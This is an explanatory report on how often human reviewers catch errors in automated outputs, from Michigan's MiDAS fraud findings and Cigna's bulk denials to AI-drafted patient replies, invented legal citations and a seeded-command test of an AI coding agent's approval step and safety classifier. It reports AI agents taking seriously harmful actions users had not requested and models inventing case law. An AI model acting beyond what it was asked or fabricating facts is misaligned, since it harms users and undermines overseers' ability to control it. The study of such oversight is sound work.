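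When a claim was labeled fraudulent, the state demanded the overpaid benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the person didn't appeal within 30 days or pay voluntarily, the state could take her tax refunds and part of her wages. Patti Jo Cahoo didn't answer a questionnaire posted to her online account, and the state demanded $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. She had stopped claiming benefits by then and admitted to deleting some of the agency's emails. The court noted that many people didn't learn of a fraud finding until the time to appeal had passed, because of errors in how the agency notified them.

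Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people hadn't appealed. It published separate results for findings made by the computer alone and those in which an investigator took part, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
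| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The Associated Press (2017) reported a higher error rate of 93% for findings by the computer alone, but this came from an earlier review of about 20,000 cases. Most reversals in the full review involved people who had been overpaid but hadn't intended to commit fraud.

The lower reversal rate for cases with an investigator suggests that human involvement helped, but it doesn't show by how much. The agency didn't divide the cases at random, so those it referred to staff may already have differed from the rest. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the referred cases also included contact with the claimant, which could have given investigators information that the computer lacked.

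It can also be hard to tell whether a person made a finding. In the case of Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, an agency witness believed that an examiner had decided she committed fraud. But the system had marked each change in the case's status as "batch", its term for an automatic step. The changes happened within seconds of each other, between 8 pm and 1 am.

Almost 10,000 of the findings were later reversed, even though an investigator had been involved. An interim report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps explain why. The agency had by then reviewed 14,454 cases that had involved staff and reversed 6,872. In 72% of the reversals, it had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Under this method, a person who earned $6,000 in six weeks and then lost her job would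 seem to have earned about $460 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks when she claimed benefits.

The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averaged wages. An investigator who followed the agency's method would have made the same mistake as the computer, however carefully she read the file. Reversals for all other reasons made up about 13% of the staff cases reviewed by that point. The court similarly found that staff could use the same decision rules as MiDAS when they made fraud findings.

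CSG, a consulting firm that advised the state, had recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions and that an examiner review each one. It would have been easier for examiners to accept a proposal than to reject it, because only rejection would have required a manager's approval. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered the penalties too harsh.

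Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later outlawed findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. Some of the people affected sued agency officials, with limited success. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, Chief Judge Sutton (2023) held that two supervisors weren't liable because the remaining plaintiffs hadn't shown that the state's procedures violated clearly established law.

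The state also changed the information staff use. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes a settlement in which the agency agreed to keep obtaining wage records that show which week the pay was for. Investigators need those records to avoid the averaging error, because a quarterly total doesn't show whether someone was working in the week she claimed benefits.

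## How often people catch errors in drafts

Few studies have measured how often people catch errors in drafts. The most direct test of AI-written replies comes from medicine, where patients message their doctors through a secure site called a patient portal. The work resembles customer support. A model drafts an answer to the patient's question, and a clinician edits the draft and sends it under her own name.

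### Twenty physicians and four wrong drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, had 20 primary care physicians answer 18 patient messages in a simulation. Each message came with an AI draft, which the physicians could edit before they "sent" it. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

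- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on Covid-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the AI-written drafts that contained errors, so they caught about one in three. At least 13 physicians missed each of the four errors, and one physician dealt with all four. Only five flagged the draft involving diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can be fatal if untreated.

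Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each erroneous draft without changing anything. At least 13 left each error in place, so at least four must have edited each draft without fixing its error.

| Outcome for each wrong draft | Physicians (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Sent without edits | 7 to 9 |
| Edited, but with the error still in it | At least 4 |
| Error dealt with | At most 7 |

In a survey after the task, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% considered them safe to use. Nineteen of the 20 had sent at least one draft with a serious error, including at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe. Their opinion had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts were sound. But a support manager who asks her team whether AI drafts are safe could get the same confident answer from people who miss most of the errors.

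The one-in-three figure is only a rough estimate. If seven of 20 physicians catch an error, the true rate among similar physicians could plausibly be from 18% to 57% (a 95% confidence interval). There were also only four errors, and others might have been easier or harder to spot.

The setting could have made the physicians more or less likely to catch errors than they would be with their own patients. They had never met these patients, whereas a family doctor might remember that a patient had surgery last month and think of a blood clot. But the physicians also knew that researchers would look at their work, and they had no patients waiting. Errors are probably also rarer in practice than four in 18, and reviewers tend to become less watchful when almost everything they check is right.

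The study had no comparison group that answered the same messages without drafts. Some physicians might have given outdated vaccine advice from memory, so the study can't show how many mistakes the drafts added. It does show that a qualified person with full power to correct drafts can still let most of a set of serious errors through.

### An earlier test with GPT-4

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, had already found that AI drafts can change what physicians tell patients. In 2023 they recruited six radiation oncologists and gave them invented messages from cancer patients. The physicians first wrote replies as they normally would, then edited drafts by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, until they considered the drafts fit to send.

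The physicians also rated the drafts' potential for harm, and saw a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%) and a risk of death in one (0.6%). The percentages are of ratings rather than drafts because 56 of the 100 cases had two raters. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the patient's problem was or what to do about it, much like the blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts in the later simulation.

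These ratings describe how dangerous the drafts were before editing, so they don't measure how often physicians catch errors. The physicians also gave them in a survey that included a question about harm, which they wouldn't ordinarily be asked when sending a draft.

Editing changed the drafts little. GPT-4's drafts averaged 169 words and the edited versions 160, while the replies that physicians wrote unaided averaged 34. Chen and colleagues also sorted the content of the replies into ten categories, such as advice to come in for an examination. The edited replies had much the same mix as the drafts and a very different mix from the physicians' own replies.

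Physicians also agreed with each other more when they had drafts. Their agreement on clinical content rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This could be an improvement, since a patient's advice shouldn't depend on which physician opens her message. But Chen and colleagues suspect that physicians may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own. If so, a wrong draft would lead several physicians to the same mistake. The drafts were less likely than the physicians' own replies to tell patients to come in, urgently or otherwise.

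GPT-4 is now several generations old, so 7.1% is a poor estimate of how often current models write dangerous drafts. The finding about editing may still hold, because it depends on how people treat a finished text.

### What clinicians do with drafts in live use

In real clinics, many AI drafts go unused. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, seven of them in live use. All seven used GPT-4 within Epic, a medical records system. Clinicians could usually choose between "Start with Draft" and "Start Blank Reply", and on average they chose the draft no more than 20% of the time. In one pilot, they used 12% of 21,323 drafts.

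When clinicians use a draft, they usually change it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that nearly all drafts need editing before they are sent. In one pilot in Hu and colleagues' review, clinicians used only 17.5% of drafts overall, and 2.6% with little or no editing. If both figures are shares of all drafts, clinicians sent about one in seven of the drafts they used almost exactly as the model wrote them.

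When clinicians use few of the AI drafts, fewer errors reach patients. Suppose that 5% of drafts are wrong and that clinicians catch a third of the errors in the drafts they use. If they use every draft, about 33 wrong replies go out per 1,000 messages. If they use one draft in five, about seven go out, or fewer if they tend to skip the bad drafts.

This protection may not carry over to customer support. The Epic pilots let clinicians choose a blank reply, whereas Zendesk's auto assist puts the draft where the empty reply box would be. Uptake can also change quickly. In the pilot where it was 2.6%, it reached 35.8% in a later phase, after nurses had joined. Hu and colleagues note that few studies have examined why clinicians who like the drafts use so few of them. Complaints in one pilot concerned tone and relevance as well as accuracy, so an unused draft doesn't necessarily mean that somebody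 noticed a mistake.

### How much clinicians would edit

In a larger study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the amount of editing without showing drafts to clinicians. They collected about 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a US hospital system. They trained models on 144,000 of these and used the rest to build three test sets totaling 700 messages, 100 of them partly synthetic.

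The study compared each model's draft with a reply that a clinician had written independently, and estimated how much of the draft she would have had to change to arrive at her own version. According to the paper's limitations section, the hospital network didn't allow the researchers to use their models on live messages. This contradicts Dartmouth's press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, which describes the research as a study of a portal that uses AI to draft replies.

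The score works sentence by sentence. Suppose that a draft has ten sentences, the clinician wants to send four, and two of the draft's sentences match what she wants. She deletes eight sentences and adds two, which makes ten changes. If nothing had matched, she would have deleted ten and added four, or 14 changes. The draft has saved her four changes out of 14, so it scores 29%. In general, if *m* is the number of matching sentences, *d* the number to delete and *a* the number to add:

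score = 2*m* / (2*m* + *d* + *a*)

Seegmiller and colleagues describe the best models' scores of 25% to 26% as a reduction in edits. The comparison is with a draft that the clinician has to delete entirely and rewrite, so the scores don't mean a quarter less work than writing a reply without a draft. In the example, a clinician with a blank reply box would have had four sentences to write and nothing to delete.

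According to the press release, physicians may spend more time editing drafts than they would writing replies themselves. That is plausible for long drafts, but the researchers didn't time anyone, and Dartmouth lists the time physicians spend as a subject for future work. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts cut about 20 seconds from clinicians' response times at New York University.

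The most useful number for judging human review comes from comparing clinicians' replies with each other. Seegmiller and colleagues took 40 messages that three clinicians had each answered and scored one clinician's reply as if it were a draft written for another clinician. These replies scored 24%, slightly below the best models, so a clinician would rewrite most of a competent colleague's reply. For example, some clinicians tell patients what to do if their symptoms get worse, while others leave this out because they think it burdens the patient.

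### Why frequent editing doesn't prove that people catch errors

Most of the edits in such a comparison reflect preference, and counting changed words can't separate them from corrections of errors. A support worker may rewrite every draft that opens with "I completely understand your frustration" because she dislikes the phrase. If she edits 80 of 100 drafts but corrects only three of the ten that are wrong, her edit rate is 80% and her catch rate is 30%.

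In Biro and colleagues' simulation, at least four physicians made edits to each wrong draft but left the error in. An administrator who saw only the edits would have counted those drafts as reviewed.

Some edits matter. Hu and colleagues describe a live pilot in which physicians kept the model's pleasantries but changed the substance of replies. In an example from Dartmouth's press release, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she constantly felt sick. The AI draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet, while a physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

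Clinicians in the study wrote their replies without seeing a draft, although the release presents this example as a physician replacing the AI's suggestion. The example therefore shows that a physician writing without a draft may ask the right question. She might not have asked it if she had first read three paragraphs about diet. Seegmiller and colleagues found that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, compared with 2% for models without special instructions or training, so clinicians reviewing drafts would often need to notice that a question is missing.

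Researchers could use existing data to estimate how often clinicians catch errors in live use. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes 146,681 sets from Stanford's health system, each with a patient's message, the AI draft and the clinician's final reply. (The total is close to Dartmouth's by coincidence.) If physicians who hadn't seen the final replies marked the errors in a few hundred of these drafts, researchers could count how many of those errors remained in the replies. This would give a better estimate than any simulation provides.

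### Support workers with AI suggestions

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of AI in customer support, followed more than 5,000 support workers as their company gave them an assistant that suggested replies during chats with customers. Workers could use, change or ignore the suggestions, but the study doesn't show how often they caught errors in them.

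With the assistant, workers resolved about 15% more issues per hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled workers improved most in both speed and quality, while the most skilled became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. The measures included chat length, the share of problems resolved and customer satisfaction.

"Generative AI at Work" didn't measure how often workers caught wrong suggestions. Resolution rates and satisfaction scores reflect some errors indirectly, because a customer who gets a useless answer may complain. They are less likely to reflect a confidently stated mistake that the customer discovers weeks later, such as a refund period that doesn't exist. The 15% gain is good evidence that suggestions can make a support team more productive, but the results are compatible with workers catching most of the wrong suggestions or only a few.

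### Planted errors in other documents

People can do much better than one in three when finding errors is their whole task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues, who planted common errors in 200 radiology reports by adding and removing text, misspelling words, and swapping left and right. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, less senior radiologists and trainees found 80.0%, and GPT-4 found 82.7%.

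These reports weren't AI drafts, and the readers were proofreading rather than trying to get through an inbox. Readers could also find many of the errors from the report alone, such as a mention of the left knee in one paragraph and the right knee in the next. By contrast, the blood clot draft in Biro and colleagues' simulation may have read well, and a physician had to think about the patient's symptoms to see what was wrong. Rates of 80% to 90% are therefore closer to what trained people can achieve when they search for errors than to what a busy worker achieves after reviewing dozens of drafts.

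Research on clinical notes has moved quickly because of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the record for the clinician to sign. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. AI models flagged possible errors in the 565 notes and then tried to refute them, and two clinicians checked samples of the results. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard the auditors applied.

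That range concerns the notes before anyone signs them, so it doesn't show how many errors clinicians catch. But it matters for calculating a catch rate, because the result depends on what counts as an error. Clinicians will appear to miss nearly everything if a strict auditor counts every missing detail, but the same clinicians may look careful if she counts only mistakes that could change a patient's treatment. Two published catch rates are comparable only if the researchers defined errors in roughly the same way.

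The little evidence available doesn't show that people miss omissions more often than false statements, even though an omission leaves nothing on the page to question. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes that physicians in a simulation by Biro and colleagues caught about a quarter to a third of each kind. The simulation included only four planted errors, so it couldn't have revealed a modest difference.

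AI reviewers, by contrast, were much better at detecting added or altered content than omissions. For the same paper, researchers built pairs of clinical notes, one correct and one with a planted error, and asked models to score them. Guessing would have put the correct note ahead 50% of the time. Eight versions of the AI reviewer scored the correct note higher 79% to 94% of the time when the faulty note contained added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it left something out. A company that has a second model check its drafts may therefore catch many false statements but fail to notice that a necessary warning is missing.

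*CARE* (2026) describes a small study of a tool that flags content missing from AI summaries of medical texts. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, read source texts alongside AI summaries and highlighted important sentences that the summaries had left out. With the tool's help, the share of omissions they highlighted themselves rose by 9.9 percentage points, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. The researchers didn't score the summaries after the clinicians had edited them, so the study doesn't show whether the clinicians repaired the omissions they noticed.

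### Invented citations in court filings

Courts provide evidence from real work that has consequences for the people who sign it. Language models sometimes invent court decisions with plausible names and reference numbers, and lawyers have filed documents that rely on them. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, covers court decisions about such cases and records who used the AI, which tool it was, what it made up and how the court responded. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, a well-known New York case from June 2023, lists a lawyer, ChatGPT and ten instances of fabricated case law.

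The programmer Simon Willison (2025) counted 116 cases in the database in May 2025. By the end of that year there were about 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill, a company that writes about legal AI, reports that the total had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. Charlotin has added about five cases a day since late December 2025.

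Most of the conditions for a useful send step hold here. The error is visible in the text. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up the cited case and find that it doesn't exist, which takes a few minutes and far less expertise than recognising ketoacidosis. A lawyer can delete the citation, and nothing happens until she files the document. The first condition, that somebody checks the draft, seems to have failed. These incidents are therefore strong evidence that a signature doesn't guarantee a check, even when it puts the signer's professional reputation at risk.

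The database's count of 2,184 doesn't measure how often people miss errors in AI-written court filings, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text. The count includes only misses, since a lawyer who finds an invented case in her draft and removes it doesn't appear in the database. It also leaves out misses that no opponent or judge noticed, and those that a court handled without a written decision.

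Some of the entries also involve people who represented themselves and may not have known how to check a citation, so they are weak evidence about review by professionals. The count also changes over time. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, which analyzed the American cases, warns that its sample isn't comprehensive and was out of date almost immediately.

The growth is just as hard to interpret. The total would rise if lawyers were checking less carefully, or if more of them were using AI and checking as carefully as before. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases, and people now send Charlotin examples, either of which would raise the total too.

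UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that leading AI legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they look up real documents before answering. Those rates measure the tools' output before a lawyer reads it, so they don't show how often lawyers catch the errors.

A court could estimate how many invented citations reach it by taking a random sample of filings and looking up every case they cite. To calculate what share of them lawyers catch, it would also need the drafts, which law firms have good reasons not to hand over. A firm could measure this privately by planting a few invented citations in its own drafts and counting how many its lawyers remove before the drafts leave the firm.

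## How often people catch errors in recommendations and approval requests

A recommendation or approval request gives a reviewer less to read than a draft does, and often she can only accept or refuse it. Researchers can measure this kind of review more easily than draft review, because they can show people a wrong answer and count how many accept it.

### One dangerous command in a long session

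Claude Code is an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the developer for approval before it acts. In August 2026, the default for many customers became "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each command, lets safe ones run and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the company's evidence for the change, including an experiment on how well people review commands.

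A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. This is a seeded error, a known mistake placed among real outputs to measure how often people catch it.

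The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the check allowed. By subtraction, 137 commands were stopped by both and 110 were allowed by both.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
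| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the check and the tester would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check caught, but only 5% of those it missed. That 5% is just six refusals, too few to prove much, but the commands that the classifier missed may also have looked harmless to people. A company that adds a person behind an automatic check can't assume that the two will miss different things.

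Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The check's refusal rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests, which would explain part of the drop.

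Developers at work might do better or worse than 13.6%. The testers had nothing to lose, whereas a developer who knows that a folder holds the only copy of her work might check a command that deletes it more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were under evaluation, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas some harmful commands in real projects look routine.

Anthropic was also testing its own product and published the results in an announcement promoting it. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. To judge the check fairly, you would also need to know how often it blocks safe commands. According to the announcement, about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included at least one block, but this doesn't show how many blocked commands were safe.

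Anthropic's data from real use is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% included a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Flagged sessions are also probably a small and unusual part of the total.

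### Rejected commands and rejected plans

In everyday use, developers approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run a command or take a similar step. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. That may well be true, but an approval rate can't prove it, and the experiment with testers is much better evidence.

The 97% also leaves out people who have stopped reviewing. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approval requests switched off, and 62% of users have at some point used that setting or told the software to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

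Developers reject 39% of plans, in which an AI agent describes what it intends to do before it starts, compared with 3% of single requests. A draft reply to a customer resembles a plan more than a command, because it consists of several sentences in ordinary language and the support worker probably has an opinion about what to write. The difference in rejection rates may therefore mean that people engage more with drafts than with requests to allow or refuse an action.

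This doesn't show that they catch more errors in drafts. Developers may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, just as clinicians rewrite sound drafts to suit their own style. Faulty plans may also be more common than faulty commands.

The number of decisions matters too. Anthropic says that developers must make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day when they handle approval requests. A support worker may see a draft with every email, so she has text to read, as with a plan, but may have as many decisions to make as those developers. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, physicians reviewed only 18 drafts and still missed about two-thirds of the errors, so having text to read was not enough for them to catch most mistakes.

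### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Researchers have studied wrong computer advice for longer in medicine than in other fields. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) summarises a 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues, in which experienced physicians examining mammograms overruled incorrect computer advice in 52% to 67% of cases. That is well above the 13.6% in the test of dangerous commands, but the physicians were specialists looking at the evidence itself, while a developer who sees only a command may have to work out what it would do.

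The same summary describes a 2003 study by Tsai and colleagues in which physicians read electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They were more accurate when the computer's advice was correct. When it was wrong, they were far less accurate than they were with no advice, so it led them to make some mistakes they wouldn't have made alone. A study without an unaided group can't show this effect.

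Both studies used computer aids from more than twenty years ago, so we can't infer much from them about how often current systems are wrong. They are more useful as evidence that professional training alone doesn't protect people from bad advice.

Doctors can also reject a great deal of advice. In a study by Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), cardiologists reviewed recommendations from an AI tool that works from medical images, and they rejected them at high but uneven rates. They said they disagreed mainly because the tool didn't take account of the patient's history and other illnesses. They may often have been right, because a doctor who knows about a patient's other conditions has information the tool lacks. But a rejection counts as catching an error only if the recommendation was wrong, and the cardiologists' explanations don't establish whether it was.

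Mahdavi and colleagues also found that cardiologists who were more confident in AI tools had to be surer of their own diagnosis before they disregarded a recommendation. Two doctors with the same doubts about the same image could therefore decide differently. If a hospital measured the catch rate of only its most sceptical cardiologists, the result would probably be misleading for the rest.

### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

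In most experiments, people know that the advice comes from a computer, so it is hard to tell whether they would have accepted the same mistake from a person. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by changing only the name on the advice.

Researchers asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review one student's exercise, already marked 5 out of 10. The exercise had five parts, and a list showed whether each was correct. The 5 was too harsh in one version, where four parts were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too generous in the other, where only one part was correct and the fair mark was 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a human colleague or an AI grading system. The teachers then gave their own mark.

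The study measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair mark. A teacher who did not change the 5 would be three points away in either version.

| Error in the proposed mark | Average distance, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too generous (fair mark 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought an AI had given it ended up further from the fair mark. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the distance was 22% greater, after adjusting for differences such as age, experience and subject. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%.

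When the mark was too generous, the AI label made no statistically significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A combined analysis found that the label's effect differed significantly between the harsh and generous versions, so the direction of the error seems to matter.

On average, teachers also stayed further from the fair mark when the mark they were reviewing was too generous than when it was too low, regardless of who had supposedly given it. This difference was larger than the effect of the AI label. Teachers were apparently more reluctant to take marks away than to add them. Support workers might similarly readily raise a refund that looks too small but leave one that looks too large, because no customer will complain about it.

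The experiment doesn't give a catch rate, because an average distance of 1.5 points could mean that half the teachers gave the fair mark and half left the 5, or that everyone moved halfway. The right answer was also unusually easy to find, since teachers could count the correct parts. Goulas and colleagues designed the exercise this way so that differences would reflect the label rather than the difficulty of the exercise. Real reviewers seldom have a list of parts to count, though they may care more about a student in their own class than about one in an online survey that took about seven minutes.

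Participants in the experiment described in *Putting a human in the loop* (2024) also gave extra weight to a machine's advice. They followed an algorithm's recommendations more closely than other people's, although the two were almost always identical. They chose to leave a decision to an algorithm rather than another person in 66% of cases, and this share rose by seven percentage points when they could adjust the recommendation. Letting people correct an algorithm can therefore make them more willing to use it, so adding a review step might lead an organisation to use more automated advice.

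### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

Discrimination is one of the main errors that organisations expect human reviewers to stop. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany to test whether reviewers stop it (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

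The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used these results to train two kinds of AI model. The "fair" kind predicted performance from age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" kind also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

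Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. One group decided alone, another had the fair AI's grades, and a third had the generic AI's grades. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done the sums or how much the applicant had paid back.

The researchers told the third group that the AI took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a grade for each characteristic, so a man might have two plus signs beside his gender and a woman two minus signs.

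Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, but this preference disappeared with the fair AI and reversed with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair AI didn't reduce bias over nationality. Overall, people were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one.

But they didn't follow either AI very often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was clearly better, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a computer's advice, rather than automation bias.

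The professionals gave the AI's advice little weight, but they gave biased advice no less weight than fair advice, and even that little weight was enough to change which gender they favoured. These results fit both of the Commission's summaries of the study, which can seem to contradict each other. EU Policy Lab (2024) said that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) said that they were just as likely to follow it whether or not it was fair.

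Frequent disagreement with an AI is thus weak evidence of good review, though a manager might take it as proof that a reviewer thinks for herself. Suppose an AI picks one of two applicants 100 times and gets 20 wrong, and a reviewer overrules 45% of its choices regardless of their quality. She corrects nine wrong choices but overturns 36 right ones, so 47 choices end up wrong instead of 20.

These decisions may not have been missed errors. The generic models predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones (about 91% compared with 85%), though the researchers didn't check this on separate data. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, so a professional who chose the man that the generic AI preferred may have been trying to earn as much as possible. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.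 The experiment is therefore good evidence that having a person decide doesn't stop discrimination, but weaker evidence about whether people can recognise it.

An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine cites research in which child welfare staff corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. It also reports a new experiment by its authors in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Staff who know a family's circumstances can check a score against them, while participants who see six facts about a stranger have little to go on beyond the recommendation.

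### Bulk denials at Cigna

In all these experiments, people at least looked at the case. In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had been rejecting claims without opening patients' files.

Cigna's PXDX system compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and treatments that the company considered acceptable for that diagnosis. The software flagged claims that didn't match, and company doctors signed off on the denials in batches, according to former employees quoted by Consumer Action (2023). The system had been in use for more than a decade and followed a list, so this case is evidence about how people review automatic recommendations in general, not about modern AI models.

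Becker's reported in *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took 10 seconds "to do 50 at a time".

Internal records showed that one medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month, as quoted in Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims*. At one minute each, those claims would have taken him 1,000 hours, and a 31-day month has only 744.

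Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. That may be a sensible use of automation, but it doesn't address the criticism, which was about the claims Cigna refused.

The figures don't show how many of the denials were wrong. Some claims may have had a coding mistake or been for a test the policy excluded, and a doctor who read the file might also have denied them. But if the patient's file contained a reason to pay the claim, such as a symptom that made an unusual test necessary, a doctor who never opened the file couldn't have found it.

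Appeals wouldn't reveal the error rate either. The list focused on tests and treatments that typically cost a few hundred dollars, and former employees said Cigna knew that many patients would pay the bill rather than appeal. In Michigan's MiDAS system, too, the agency discovered most of the wrong fraud findings only when it reviewed cases that nobody had appealed.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. According to Crooks and Liars (2023), one plaintiff, Suzanne Kisting-Leung, had been referred for an ultrasound because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer, and another, Ayesha Smiley, had taken a vitamin D test that her doctor ordered. The complaint called PXDX an "improper scheme" to deny payments automatically. These are allegations, not court findings.

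This arrangement formally required a qualified doctor's approval, and a log would have shown that approval on every claim. The time spent per claim shows how cursory the review was, and a company can measure this time for its own reviewers without knowing which outputs were wrong.

### Whether a person and an AI do better together

Researchers can also study review more generally by testing whether adding a person improves the final result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution.

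The main measure compares the pair with whichever did better alone. Experiments score performance in different units, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (average of the pair − average of the better one alone) / standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how widely scores vary, and the full formula includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. A *g* of 0 means the pair did as well as the better of the two, and a negative value means it did worse.

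| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, decision tasks only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, creation tasks only | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but the organisation would have got better results from the person or the AI alone, whichever performed better. In decision tasks, participants chose from a fixed set of options, as a support worker does when she accepts or refuses a refund. In creation tasks, they produced open-ended work, such as a text. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, since the estimate is based on only 34 results and its confidence interval includes zero. But the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

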